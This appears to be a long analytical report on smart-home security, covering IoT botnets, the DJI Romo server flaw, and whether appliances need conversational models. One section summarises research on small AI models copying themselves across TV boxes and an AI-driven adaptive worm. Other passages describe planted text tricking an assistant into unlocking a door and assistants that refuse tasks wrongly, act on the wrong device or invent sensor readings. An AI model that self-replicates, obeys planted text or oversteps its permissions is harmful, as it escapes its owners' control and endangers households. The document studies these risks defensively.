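Leaving a general model out of an oven doesn't make the oven secure. Intruders were taking over cameras and video recorders years before any household device could hold an open conversation. How much security a maker gains by leaving the model out depends partly on how real break-ins happen, and four questions help to sort them:

- How did the intruder get in?
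- Which permission caused the harm?
- Did conversation play any part, either in the way in or in what the intruder obtained?
- Would least privilege have limited the damage?

This section covers only cases in which someone gained access to other people's devices. It excludes the attacks on Gemini's window and boiler controls because researchers ran them in their own homes.

### Four cases from Mirai to Kimwolf

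Mirai spread in 2016 and turned internet cameras, video recorders and home routers into a botnet, a set of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. It logged in with about 60 factory-set combinations of user name and password that owners had never changed. At its peak it held around 600,000 devices. That October, attackers used Mirai devices to flood Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites, and many people in the United States couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. The cameras' owners lost very little. The flood was possible because their cameras were allowed to send any traffic to any address, which few of them knew.

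In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American cities. A family in Minnesota heard theirs shout racial slurs. Ecovacs blamed reused passwords, saying the intruders had tried logins leaked from other websites. Watching through the camera was also supposed to require a PIN, but two security researchers had already shown that only the phone app checked it, so an intruder who bypassed the app didn't need the PIN.

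Many of the cheap Android television boxes, tablets and projectors infected by BadBox 2.0 already carried the malware when they were sold, so its operators didn't need to break into them. Other devices picked it up when first switched on or from unofficial app stores. The security company Human counted more than a million affected devices in March 2025, and Google, which sued the alleged operators that July, put the figure above ten million. The operators made money from fake clicks on adverts and by renting out the households' internet connections, so that their customers' traffic seemed to come from ordinary homes.

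By the end of 2025 another botnet, Kimwolf, had taken over roughly two million devices, most of them also cheap Android television boxes. Many of these boxes accepted maintenance commands without a login. Other software on the same home network could relay an intruder's traffic to the boxes, whose makers had presumably assumed that only the household could reach them.

The table adds DJI's Romo vacuum, whose case comes next.

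| Incident | Way in | Permission that caused the harm | Part played by conversation | Would least privilege have limited the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | Factory-set passwords | Send any traffic to any address | None | Yes, if each device could contact only the few addresses it needed |
| Ecovacs, 2024 | Reused passwords, according to the company | Watch, drive and speak through the vacuum from anywhere | None | Yes, if the vacuum had no remote viewing or speech; otherwise only a little |
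| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | Hostile software on the device, often before sale | Send any traffic; install more software | None | Hardly, on the device itself |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | Maintenance access with no login | Send any traffic; install more software | None | Yes, if the maker had switched maintenance access off before sale |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | A server that didn't check which vacuum a login was for | Stream pictures and sound; read map data | None in the way in; voice control was one reason for the microphone | Yes, almost entirely |

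BadBox is the exception because least privilege needs someone honest to enforce it. A maker or supplier that plants hostile software also controls the firmware, which is in the trusted computing base for every rule the device has. A limit set elsewhere, such as in the home's router, could still help. But while an oven needs to reach only its maker's server, a television box streams video from many addresses, so the box's list of permitted destinations would be long and hard to maintain.

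The three botnets did most of their damage to people outside the house. A family whose camera helps to knock out a website still has a working camera, so they have little reason to pay extra for one that can't be used in such attacks. This may explain why unrestricted outgoing traffic was still doing harm nine years after Mirai.

A general assistant could give an oven permission to open any web page, which the oven never had before, because the full assistant in the oven's permission table may do so. But if the model runs in the cloud, the cloud service can fetch the recipe, and the oven needs permission to contact only one more destination, the cloud service itself.

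### One login and 7,000 vacuums

DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, began selling the Romo in Europe in October 2025 for €1,299 to €1,899. The features Notebookcheck listed at the time suggested a fairly careful design: encrypted video, a second login step before the first use of the cameras, and a way to disable the camera functions.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to work out how DJI's phone app communicates with DJI's servers, and then wrote his own app. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reports that through it he also had access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries.

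The fault was in DJI's message server. Each vacuum sends reports to this server under its own label, and the owner's phone requests everything under that label, using a token that belongs to one customer. The server checked that the token was genuine but not which vacuums it covered, so any customer could request every vacuum's messages. According to DroneXL (2026), Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes.

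He could watch live pictures, turn on microphones and draw up floor plans of strangers' homes. The vacuums' internet addresses also gave their approximate locations. DJI's portable power stations used the same system, and TechSpot puts the total at more than 10,000 devices, about 6,700 of them vacuums. This illustrates the risk behind Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, since a fault in a system built for one product exposed the owners of another.

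Azdoufal took his findings to the technology site The Verge instead of exploiting them. DJI told Popular Science that it had found the fault itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February, which owners did not have to install themselves. But DroneXL, drawing on The Verge's reporting, says a DJI spokesperson declared the fault fixed shortly before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's review unit, were still sending him data. DJI had not yet applied the first patch to every server. On 17 February, owners could still view their own Romo's camera without the PIN, and The Verge was withholding details of a more serious flaw while DJI worked on it.

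DJI also pointed out that the connections had always been encrypted, but encryption protects a message on its way to the server, and Azdoufal was reading messages that the server had sent him. DroneXL had earlier praised the Romo for storing its maps on the device and not in the cloud. Azdoufal could still produce floor plans, so where a maker stores data matters less than who can request it from the device.

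The message server lacked a rule limiting each token to messages from vacuums registered to its owner. Servers of this kind commonly support such rules, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation had required them half a century earlier. Azdoufal needed access only to his own vacuum, but without the rule, his token gave him access to nearly 7,000.

Azdoufal used AI, but the vacuum's security system did not. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, uses the case to introduce a warning about AI agents with broad access to company data, and cites a report by the security company Thales on how hard it is to enforce least privilege there. The warning may be sound, but the Romo's server would have had the same flaw if language models did not exist. Popular Science makes the more relevant point that coding assistants let people with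 less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. That would make ordinary faults more dangerous in every connected device, with or without a conversational model.

### Why a vacuum had a microphone

DJI included the microphone deliberately. The Romo's manual lists it alongside two cameras, a laser sensor and a loudspeaker (DJI, 2025). Techreviewer, which tested the vacuum, describes two uses for it. The owner could open a live camera view in the app and listen and speak through the robot, which Techreviewer compares to a mobile surveillance camera. The robot also had a built-in voice assistant, "Hey ROMO", which worked in Chinese and English.

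Neither use helps to clean a floor. Nor did DJI need the microphone for people who prefer to give orders through a smart speaker, an option that DroneDJ (2025) mentioned when the Romo first appeared, because the smart speaker has a microphone of its own. (Techreviewer found that the links to Alexa, Google Home and Siri were not yet working.)

The two uses need different permissions, which a single "microphone" entry on a permission list would not distinguish. A voice assistant has to record a command after its wake word, and a narrow one can do that without sending any sound out of the house. Listening in from the office requires the vacuum to stream live sound through DJI's servers on request from the app. Azdoufal could turn on strangers' microphones remotely, which matches the listening feature much better than the assistant. If DJI had included only voice control, the vacuum would still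 have had a microphone, but there would probably have been no live sound on the server for him to access.

Of the five cases, the Romo comes closest to implicating speech, but the link is weak. Voice control helped justify the microphone, which DJI might have left out if remote listening had been its only use. A general assistant would also justify a microphone, and would give manufacturers a stronger reason to send sound to a server. DJI seems to have taken the complaint seriously. In September it launched the second-generation Romo 2, which Campbell (2026) describes in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* as partly a response to such concerns.

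### Whether a model's hardware attracts intruders

In all these cases, the intruders could use internet connections, cameras and loudspeakers. None of them needed the devices' computing power, and a camera or vacuum has little to spare. That could change if makers build appliances that run a conversational model on their own chips. Running the model locally is good for privacy but requires much more memory and a faster processor than an oven needs to cook. An intruder might want that hardware to run their own model.

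On 12 October, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They expect such a program to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. Even at that pace, if the number doubled every three days and the program never ran out of suitable devices, one copy would become a million in about two months.

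One part of the study tested whether cheap hardware can run a useful model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 55-word answer would take about three minutes. The 15 boxes, which cost about $825 in total, would produce about 25,000 words a day. That is too slow for conversation but perhaps fast enough for a program that doesn't need quick answers.

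Another part tested whether a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) could spread across eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers put the worm on one machine and told it to spread. Of the models tested whose parameters anyone can download, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

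Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed." He objected that the researchers had used their own software to launch the AI programs, instructed them to spread, and deliberately left the target machines open, with no login.

Kurtzer is right that nobody saw a model decide to escape or break through a defence. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound on real-world success because of the open access. But open access is less artificial than Kurtzer suggests, since Kimwolf found a great many television boxes that also required no login.

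A more serious limit seems to be that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman worry about a replicator with no central point to shut off, but this one could be shut off at the server. The television-box test and the copying test each cover part of the danger, but neither shows a model that runs on cheap devices and spreads from them by itself.

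In June, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, presented a worm built around a downloadable model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, they released it on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm generated an approach for each machine it reached, whereas older worms carry a fixed set of attacks and can be stopped by repairing the faults those attacks exploit. Over 15 seven-day runs, it gained control of an average of 23 machines per run and copied itself to 20.

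The researchers modelled a company's network and put common weaknesses on the machines beforehand. The average of 20 out of 33 therefore doesn't predict what would happen in a home, which may have nine connected devices and no server. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not work on the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, and said that AI can also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses.

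The most useful detail for household devices is how the worm divided its work. Machines with a graphics processor ran copies of the model. Weaker machines couldn't, so they extended the worm's reach and sent their queries to the stronger ones. In a design like this, even a small connected device has some value to an intruder, and one that can run a model has much more because it can process queries from other devices.

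Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes. A refrigerator with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold by itself what Zhou and Freeman had to spread over 15 boxes, and would avoid the delay of passing every step of the calculation between them. Ordinary oven controllers and speakers that send everything to the cloud have far less memory, so most of today's talking devices are poor targets for this purpose.

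In a single household, a gaming computer is a much better target than any refrigerator. But a maker sells the same refrigerator to hundreds of thousands of homes, where it stays on day and night for perhaps 15 years, and a flaw found in one is a flaw in all of them. Gaming computers vary more, and their owners replace and update them more often.

The hardware argument is therefore a reason for caution about large local models, though a weaker one than the headlines about smart ovens imply. It applies to any device with enough memory and processing power, whether or not the device talks. A refrigerator with the same chips for recognising vegetables would be just as attractive a target, and one that recognises only spoken commands could run on far less hardware. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to "harden our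 systems", which for a television box would begin with requiring a login.

### Counting the causes

Intruders got into two of the five sets of devices through passwords, and into one each through an open maintenance connection, an unchecked token and software planted on the device. None of them got in by talking to a device or planting text for a model to read, so removing conversational models would have stopped none of the five break-ins. Bondu's toy chats also leaked through a careless login, though in that case conversation made the leak worse. Someone who wants to prevent the next large botnet should spend the money on unique passwords, closed maintenance access and servers that check every request.

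These five well-known cases don't show that conversation is safe, because they are a very small sample and not a random one. Even in a random sample of five, a cause behind 45% of all break-ins would be absent about one time in twenty.

None of these break-ins depended on a device that reads its owner's calendar or messages. General assistants that control locks and heaters have been in many homes for less than two of the ten years since Mirai. An absence of incidents before 2025 is therefore almost no evidence about their safety, and an absence since then is only weak evidence.

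Attacks through an assistant would also be harder to notice. Mirai sent enough traffic to knock out famous websites, and security companies can count a botnet's devices from outside. If a line in a school schedule made an assistant unlock a family's back door, the lock's history would show a valid command from the owner's account, and the family might assume a teenager had sent it. Even if they suspected the assistant, they would need to see what it had read just before the command, which an ordinary owner may have no way to do.

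Criminals may also not have needed to exploit assistants yet. While two million television boxes accept commands from anyone who can reach them, there is little point in planting text in an invitation to trick an assistant. As makers close the easy openings, which they should, the harder ones become relatively more attractive. Planted-text attacks could then rise as password attacks fall, even if assistants are no less secure than before.

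Public catalogues alone won't correct the count. The AI Incident Database lists the Romo case even though the fault was a missing access check in an ordinary message server, so counting its entries could overstate AI's role. An attack through a real assistant might never be listed if nobody noticed it. Amazon and Google are best placed to fill the gap because the requests pass through their servers. They could publish how often text from outside the household led an assistant to attempt a device command, and how many of those commands went through.

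## Weighing what open conversation gives the household

Amazon and Google also hold the best evidence on the benefits of conversation, in their records of what people ask for. If nearly all of those requests are for timers, songs and lights, narrow voice control would serve most homes about as well as a general model. If people often ask for things that no stored pattern covers, the maker of a talking oven has a better case for the extra permissions.

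### What people ask for

The public figures are old and limited. *Intelligent Virtual Assistant knows Your Life* (2018) examined what Amazon's cloud had stored about one person who used Alexa on five devices for four months in 2017. Shopping-list items made up 57% of the entries, to-do items 17%, and alarms and reminders 7%. The count covers stored items, not requests, so the person could have switched on a lamp every evening without adding to it. The percentages also match whole numbers out of 82, which suggests that they cover only a small part of the study's roughly 2,000 log entries.

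*Making Privacy Graspable* (2019) cites a better-known study by Ammari and colleagues, *Music, Search, and IoT* ("IoT" means "internet of things", or connected devices such as lamps). Fixed commands suit music and lamps but not search, which can mean a question on any subject. People were evidently asking such questions years before household assistants could answer them well.

mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) is a German review of Alexa+ by a long-time owner of several Echo speakers, who switched Alexa+ off in exasperation after a week. He had found the old Alexa useful for lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and the radio. A fixed list of commands could cover all of these.

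Past use of voice assistants probably understates the demand for conversation, though, since people stop asking for things that don't work. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* describes how its reviewer, who had been moving his home away from Alexa, began talking to his speakers much more often after the upgrade.

### Disabled and older users

Voice control matters most to someone who can't see an oven's touchscreen or turn its knob. Most of that benefit comes from speech, not open conversation. "Set the oven to 180 degrees" works on a narrow system too, provided the oven reads the setting back and explains errors aloud instead of beeping, which takes a few dozen recorded words.

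For some people, the difficulty starts when the device turns their speech into words, before it interprets them. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) studies this step. Nearly all of its Alexa commands are fixed tasks, such as setting an alarm or turning off the bedroom light, with an occasional open question about how to bake chocolate chip cookies. The researchers chose the commands, so the list doesn't show what the participants wanted from Alexa. But if an oven transcribes someone's "forty" as "fourteen", that person needs a better speech recogniser, whether or not the oven has a conversational model.

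A general model can help with hesitant speech. The Consumer Reports reviewer found that the old Alexa regularly failed to understand his five-year-old's requests when they included "ums", pauses and repeated words, while Alexa+ understood almost every request. Such a model might also help an adult who speaks haltingly after a stroke, though one child is slim evidence for that.

The gain is clearer for open questions. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents and Knowledge Graphs for Improving News Search* (2023), a German study on assisted living, compared how the assistants of the time handled requests for news. When asked for political news, Siri found nothing, Alexa played a general 100-second bulletin, and Google Assistant played a 13-minute podcast about Kosovo and Serbia. Several other requests brought up a page of web results, which is useless to someone who can't read a screen. A current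 model can summarise the news on almost any subject and answer a follow-up question.

A model can also help people who don't use speech. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) compares voice-based ways of using Alexa with a touch interface that can run on a tablet. In the touch interface, the user picks a verb, and a language model suggests eight basic commands that begin with it, based on the devices in the home and the user's earlier commands. This makes fixed commands easier to find.

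The accessibility case for talking appliances would be much stronger with a trial in which the same disabled people did the same jobs on a narrow system and a general one.

### Vague wishes and routines

Fixed commands work badly when people describe a problem instead of an action. A maker could program a device to recognize "I'm cold", but not every complaint a family might make. When the Consumer Reports reviewer said "it's really damp in the bathroom", Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. It also accepted three commands in one sentence and set up a rule to turn on the garden lights if a camera detected motion at night. Google's *Gemini for Home* gives the example of turning off every light except those in the office.

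Two recent benchmarks measure how well models do this in simulated homes. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks. In the version closest to real use, the model starts with a list of rooms and devices and has to look up everything else. It passes a control task only if the right devices end up in the right state and all the others stay unchanged. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 600 requests, half of them impossible to fulfil, and uses a simulator in which rooms warm up and dry out over time. The table gives results for the model with the highest average in *SMH-Bench*, and for GPT-5.1 on the possible requests in *SimuHome*.

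| Request | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro, *SMH-Bench* | GPT-5.1, SimuHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | How humid is the kitchen? | 88% | 100% |
| Plain command | Set the air purifier's fan to full speed | 94% | 86% |
| Vague wish | It feels sticky in here | 92% | 80% |
| Several devices with conditions | Turn on the fans wherever humidity is above 60% | 84.4% | Not a separate category |
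| Use of a remembered preference | Set it the same way as before | 86% | Not tested |
| Rule or schedule | Turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes | 64% | 56% to 72% |

The scores for vague wishes are the best evidence for using a general model, since narrow voice control would answer most such remarks with an error beep. Both models predate the current ones, which probably score higher. *SMH-Bench* also found that models do worse in larger homes. On the tasks it compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 95.3% in small homes to 83.8% in one with 135 devices. A home with nine devices is close to the easy end of that range.

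Models are much worse at rules and schedules. None of the 13 models in *SMH-Bench* got more than 71% of them right. Seo and colleagues convincingly attribute this to a lack of immediate feedback. When a direct command fails, the model receives an error message and can try again, and more than 40% of the successful runs on plain commands included such a recovery. When the model schedules something for later, the system confirms only that it has saved the instructions, so a mistake goes unnoticed until, for example, the lights stay on that night.

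Models also handle some impossible requests badly. GPT-5.1 responded correctly to only half of the vague requests that the home's devices couldn't satisfy. When someone asked GPT-4.1 to warm a kitchen that had no heat pump, it ran the one in the living room. That wastes a little electricity, but the same kind of substitution with an oven could start a fire.

The more accurate model was also slower. GPT-5.1 took an average of 109 seconds to handle a vague wish, which is too long to wait for a fan to turn on. GPT-4.1 took 24 seconds but got only 44% right, or 62% when Seo and colleagues allowed for lights it had set to brighten gradually.

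### Finding faults

A general model might also work out why the house is cold. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 samples, half of which contained a fault, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at once. The samples were either snapshots of the whole home or timed sequences of events.

On snapshots, GPT-5 found 69% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 5.5% of the normal samples. At that rate, a home that ran a check every hour would get about one false alarm a day. Gemini 3 Pro found 85% of the faults, but its false-alarm rate of 29.7% would mean about seven a day.

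The sequences were harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 67.6%, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were correct. Half the samples were faulty, so a program that always reported a fault would have scored 66.7%.

These tests suit an assistant that watches the house without being asked. Someone who asks why the bedroom is cold already knows that something is wrong, so false alarms matter less than identifying the right device. The models also did this poorly. On a scale where 1 means naming exactly the devices at fault, the best score was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences. Showing the models a few worked examples helped them detect faults, so a maker that supplied examples for its own appliance might get better results.

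### Basic commands on Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

People won't put up with a clever assistant that fails to turn on the lights. The evidence comes mostly from reviews and forum posts, which show what can go wrong but not how often.

The mobiFlip reviewer found that lights responded slowly and that Alexa+ confused rooms and devices. Once, when he named a lamp and a brightness, Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating. Another reviewer, whom the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes, found that lights and the thermostat responded fast enough, but she waited more than ten seconds for the weather. The old Alexa could run her bathroom fan for 15 minutes on request. Alexa+ sometimes turned it on and never turned it off, and a dozen attempts produced no consistent result. The benchmarks showed the same weakness in scheduling. When Amazon announced its language model for Alexa, it described getting such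 models to take the right actions reliably as an unsolved challenge.

Google's assistant had a worse start but seems to be improving. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints that lights which used to respond in under five seconds now took 20 to 40, and that a request to turn off the kitchen lights could turn on a bedroom television. It also noted that complaints come from a small, vocal share of users. On 12 November, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) described lights and timers as still being "recurring headaches". Eleven days later, *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) described a Reddit user who had expected the switch to go badly and was impressed by how quickly the lights responded.

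The delays therefore look like an engineering problem that Google can fix. Choosing the wrong device is more serious because it also violates least privilege. A request about a lamp should never give the assistant access to the heating.

Owners who want only the basics may not be able to keep the older system. The mobiFlip reviewer went back to the old Alexa, but Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* warns that a home can't return to Google Assistant after switching.

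### Asking about security in plain words

Conversation could also improve security. Under the principle of psychological acceptability, protection should be easy to use, but many owners don't understand the permissions they have granted, as the SmartThings battery monitor showed. An owner who could ask "what can open the front door?" might learn that the kitchen speaker can, and then remove its access.

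The evidence for this is indirect, and none of it shows that owners end up with safer settings. The Consumer Reports reviewer set up his garden-light rule in a sentence, whereas the old Alexa app required "If, Then" statements and many checkboxes. Models also answer most questions about the state of a home correctly. Zou and colleagues give the example of an assistant warning an absent owner about an unlocked door, and mention several security helpers built on language models, including ChatIoT.

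Some of the evidence counts against open conversation. If a model gets a third of rules wrong, an owner who asks it to lock the door every night at eleven may believe the door is locked when it isn't. Assistants can also be wrong about their own abilities, which is a serious flaw in something that explains permissions. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) describes a speaker that refused to play white noise, said it could only broadcast messages, and then played the noise after the user coaxed it. PiunikaWeb also collected complaints about invented sensor readings.

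A security helper should therefore take its answers from the actual list of permissions, and it needs only the right to read that list. If it could also change the settings, planted text might cause it to do so. The owner can change them on an ordinary screen instead. A plain page headed "What can open this door" might work just as well without a model. To find out, researchers could ask two groups of owners to stop a speaker from opening a lock, one group using the page and the other using conversation, and then check whether the speaker can still open the locks.

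### Where the conversation can happen

Even where conversation is useful, the appliance may not need to provide it. The last column of the table covers both a model on the appliance's own chip and a microphone in the appliance that connects to a cloud model.

| Benefit | Where a model could provide it | Does the appliance itself need to converse? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and general questions | Phone or speaker | No |
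| Vague wishes and routines across several devices | Hub or speaker | No, since one appliance can't control the rest |
| Fault-finding | Phone or hub, if the appliance shares its readings | No |
| Explaining security settings | Phone or hub | No |
| Hands-free control for a disabled user | Phone, speaker or hub | No, though narrow voice control in the appliance may be simpler |
| Open conversation in a home with no phone, speaker or hub | Only the appliance | Yes |

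Products already on sale support most of these answers. Roepel (2026), in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, reports that Gemini works on devices released as early as 2016, so a family may not need new hardware. Amazon has given device makers tools for connecting more of their products' features to Alexa+, according to Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*. An oven maker can therefore offer spoken control without building a conversational model into the oven. Speed isn't a strong objection either. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop*, reports that Google has improved how its hubs control compatible lights directly over the home network, which should make the lights respond faster.

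A conversational model can work better on a phone than on a household device. TechRadar's *Think twice about upgrading to Gemini for Home* describes an early version that would not control lights from a Nest Hub, Google's smart display, although Gemini on a phone could.

Moving conversation to a hub does add a security risk. The plain-chat oven can control only itself, while a hub that answers the same cooking question may also be able to read the calendar and unlock the front door. For a recipe, a chat app with no connection to the home is safer than either, because it can't operate any device there.

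## Trying narrower designs on the same tasks

If a phone or a hub can handle the conversation, the appliance only has to take commands. At least five designs let it do so, from the least general to the most:

- Buttons and an app: the person picks a setting on a dial or screen.
- Fixed phrases: the device recognises only the sentences on a stored list.
- Speech to command: a recogniser trained for one product turns sound straight into a command, without writing down the words.
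- A command-only model: a language model interprets free wording, but can choose only from a list of device commands.
- A general conversational model.

Fixed phrases, speech to command and command-only models are all narrow forms of voice control, but they differ in how much variation in wording they can handle.

### From sound to command

Home Assistant, open-source home-automation software that people run on their own hardware, has a fixed-phrase recogniser called Speech-to-Phrase. It fills sentence templates such as "set the {light} to red" with the names of lights in the home, then matches what it hears against the resulting sentences. Home Assistant's *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025) describes experiments with limiting that template to lights that can change colour. The recogniser can output only words that appear in its sentences. According to Home Assistant's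 *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025), that rules out shopping lists, named timers and broadcast messages, though owners can add their own sentences.

A speech-to-command engine infers a command directly from sound, without making a transcript. The best known is Rhino, from the company Picovoice. The oven's maker defines in advance a set of intents (what the person wants, such as "heat") and slots (the details, such as a temperature), and Rhino identifies these in what the person says. Picovoice's *Rhino Speech-to-Intent* recommends this for products with a limited number of commands, such as coffee machines. An engine like this can't output an intent or a value that the maker left out, and it produces no text of the conversation that could be stored or leaked.

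A command-only model starts from text, so it needs an ordinary speech recogniser in front of it. Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, describe a design that would handle "dim the living room light to 40%" like this:

1. The software lists the rooms in the home, adds the option "none", and has the model give each option a probability.
2. It takes the most probable room and does the same with the devices in that room.
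3. It does the same with the things that device can do.
4. It multiplies the three probabilities and refuses the request if the result is below 0.27. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.65, so the command goes ahead, but 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.25, so it doesn't.
5. Ordinary code reads the number 40 from the sentence and checks that the light accepts it.

The model only scores options and never generates text. It can still pick the wrong lamp, but it can't make up a device, set a brightness of 150% or produce a message claiming that someone's bank has called.

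A small model trained on commands can still produce other text. Google's FunctionGemma, which has 270 million parameters, turns requests into calls to other programs, but according to *FunctionGemma* (2025) it can also switch to natural language to summarise the results. *DESAMO* (2025), a prototype for older people, uses a prompt to guide a general audio model, so that "It's getting hot" produces the command to turn on the air conditioner. With either model, the device maker still needs a checking layer that discards everything except valid commands.

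### Ten requests

In the table, "yes" means the design does the right thing. If a request is impossible or unclear, the right thing is to refuse or ask for clarification. The command-only results for the third to sixth requests come from a small trial by Masood and colleagues. The other entries are judgements based on how the designs work.

| Request | Buttons and app | Fixed phrases | Speech to command | Command-only model | General model |
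|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oven to 180" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Could you get the oven going at one-eighty?" | Yes | If listed | If trained for it | Yes | Yes |
| "Turn on the bedroom AC" (there isn't one) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| "Turn off the light" (there are two) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| "Turn on the living room light at 40 and make it 2 degrees cooler" | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
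| "Make it a bit warmer" (it is 21°C) | Yes | If listed | If trained for it | No | Yes |
| "It's too dark in here" | Yes | If listed | If trained for it | Usually | Yes |
| "Add eggs to the shopping list" | Yes, by typing | No | No | No | Yes |
| "How long does cooked rice keep?" | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the answer is right |
| "Make the kitchen comfortable for my mother" | One device at a time | No | No | No | Sometimes |

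Buttons do well because the person does all the interpreting, though they are little help to someone whose hands are covered in dough.

A more general design can be worse at a simple job. Trail responded to a request for a bit more warmth with 26°C, when the expected answer was 22°C. A fixed phrase that raises the temperature by one degree can't make that mistake.

On other requests, restricting the output helped a lot. Masood and colleagues ran the same trial on three small models that wrote their commands freely. Trail got the command for "good night, secure the front door" right, but all three of these models got it wrong, and the largest wrote an instruction to unlock the door before locking it.

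The request about the mother is hard because it leaves out her preferences. A general model could ask for them or look them up in its memory. But if she visits every Sunday, somebody could save her preferred heating, lighting and fan settings once, under the phrase "Mum's here". The hardest request on the list then becomes a fixed phrase, and no model needs to store anything about her.

### Accuracy, noise and rephrasing

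Much of the evidence on speech-to-command systems comes from the companies that sell them. Picovoice reports in *Rhino Speech-to-Intent* that Rhino got 97.3% of spoken coffee orders right, compared with 84.3% for Amazon Lex and 77.3% for Google Dialogflow, two cloud services for building voice assistants. Picovoice's *Natural Language Understanding Benchmark* made the test demanding by adding noise to recordings of 50 people with different accents and counting an order as wrong if a single detail was wrong. But an average over 50 speakers can still hide poor results for one accent, and Picovoice chose a task that suits its product. In *Jaco*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif (2022) ran their own offline assistant on the same recordings but copied Rhino's results from Picovoice, so their paper doesn't confirm them.

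Sensory, another vendor, describes a test on a real microwave in which its built-in commands completed 93% of tasks and Amazon's assistant completed 55%. Sensory later bought Vocalize.ai, the independent testing laboratory that ran the test.

Better evidence comes from a study of drones, which also have a short list of commands. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) tested spontaneous speech from untrained people. Going directly from speech to command was right 93% of the time, compared with 79% for transcribing the speech first and then interpreting it. The 93% result used a speech model specialised in French. A generic multilingual model reached only 68%, so manufacturers can't assume that an engine will work equally well in every language they sell in.

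In the light-control test by Bermuth and colleagues, narrow systems had more trouble with rephrased requests than with misheard words. Jaco and a commercial system called Houndify both got 10.8% of words wrong, but Jaco, which builds its language models from example sentences, carried out 85.4% of the requests correctly and Houndify only 54.5%. Houndify often failed to understand sentences like "it's too dark in here". Alexa, tested years before Alexa+, carried out 79.2% correctly.

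Names are another weak point. On music requests in French, Jaco got 48.0% right and Alexa 88.9%, partly because Jaco had no guide to how people pronounce artists' names. This problem affects speakers but not ovens.

Small speech recognisers can handle kitchen noise much better than other people talking. *Oído* (Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez, 2026) runs an open-vocabulary English recogniser on a chip module that costs about $5. With its language model, the recogniser got 3.3% of words wrong in clean recordings, 4.2% in loud kitchen noise, 11.4% with kitchen noise and an echoing room, and 24.7% with four other people talking loudly. If those errors fell evenly, a four-word command would be transcribed correctly about 84% of the time in the noisy kitchen and 32% of the time among the talkers. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026), which runs on a Raspberry Pi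 5 (a small, cheap computer), got 4.1% of words wrong in a quiet room and 14.2% at 70 decibels.

A fixed list can help the recogniser get some of these commands right, since it only has to choose among the allowed phrases. The list won't help it tell "forty" from "fourteen" if both are allowed.

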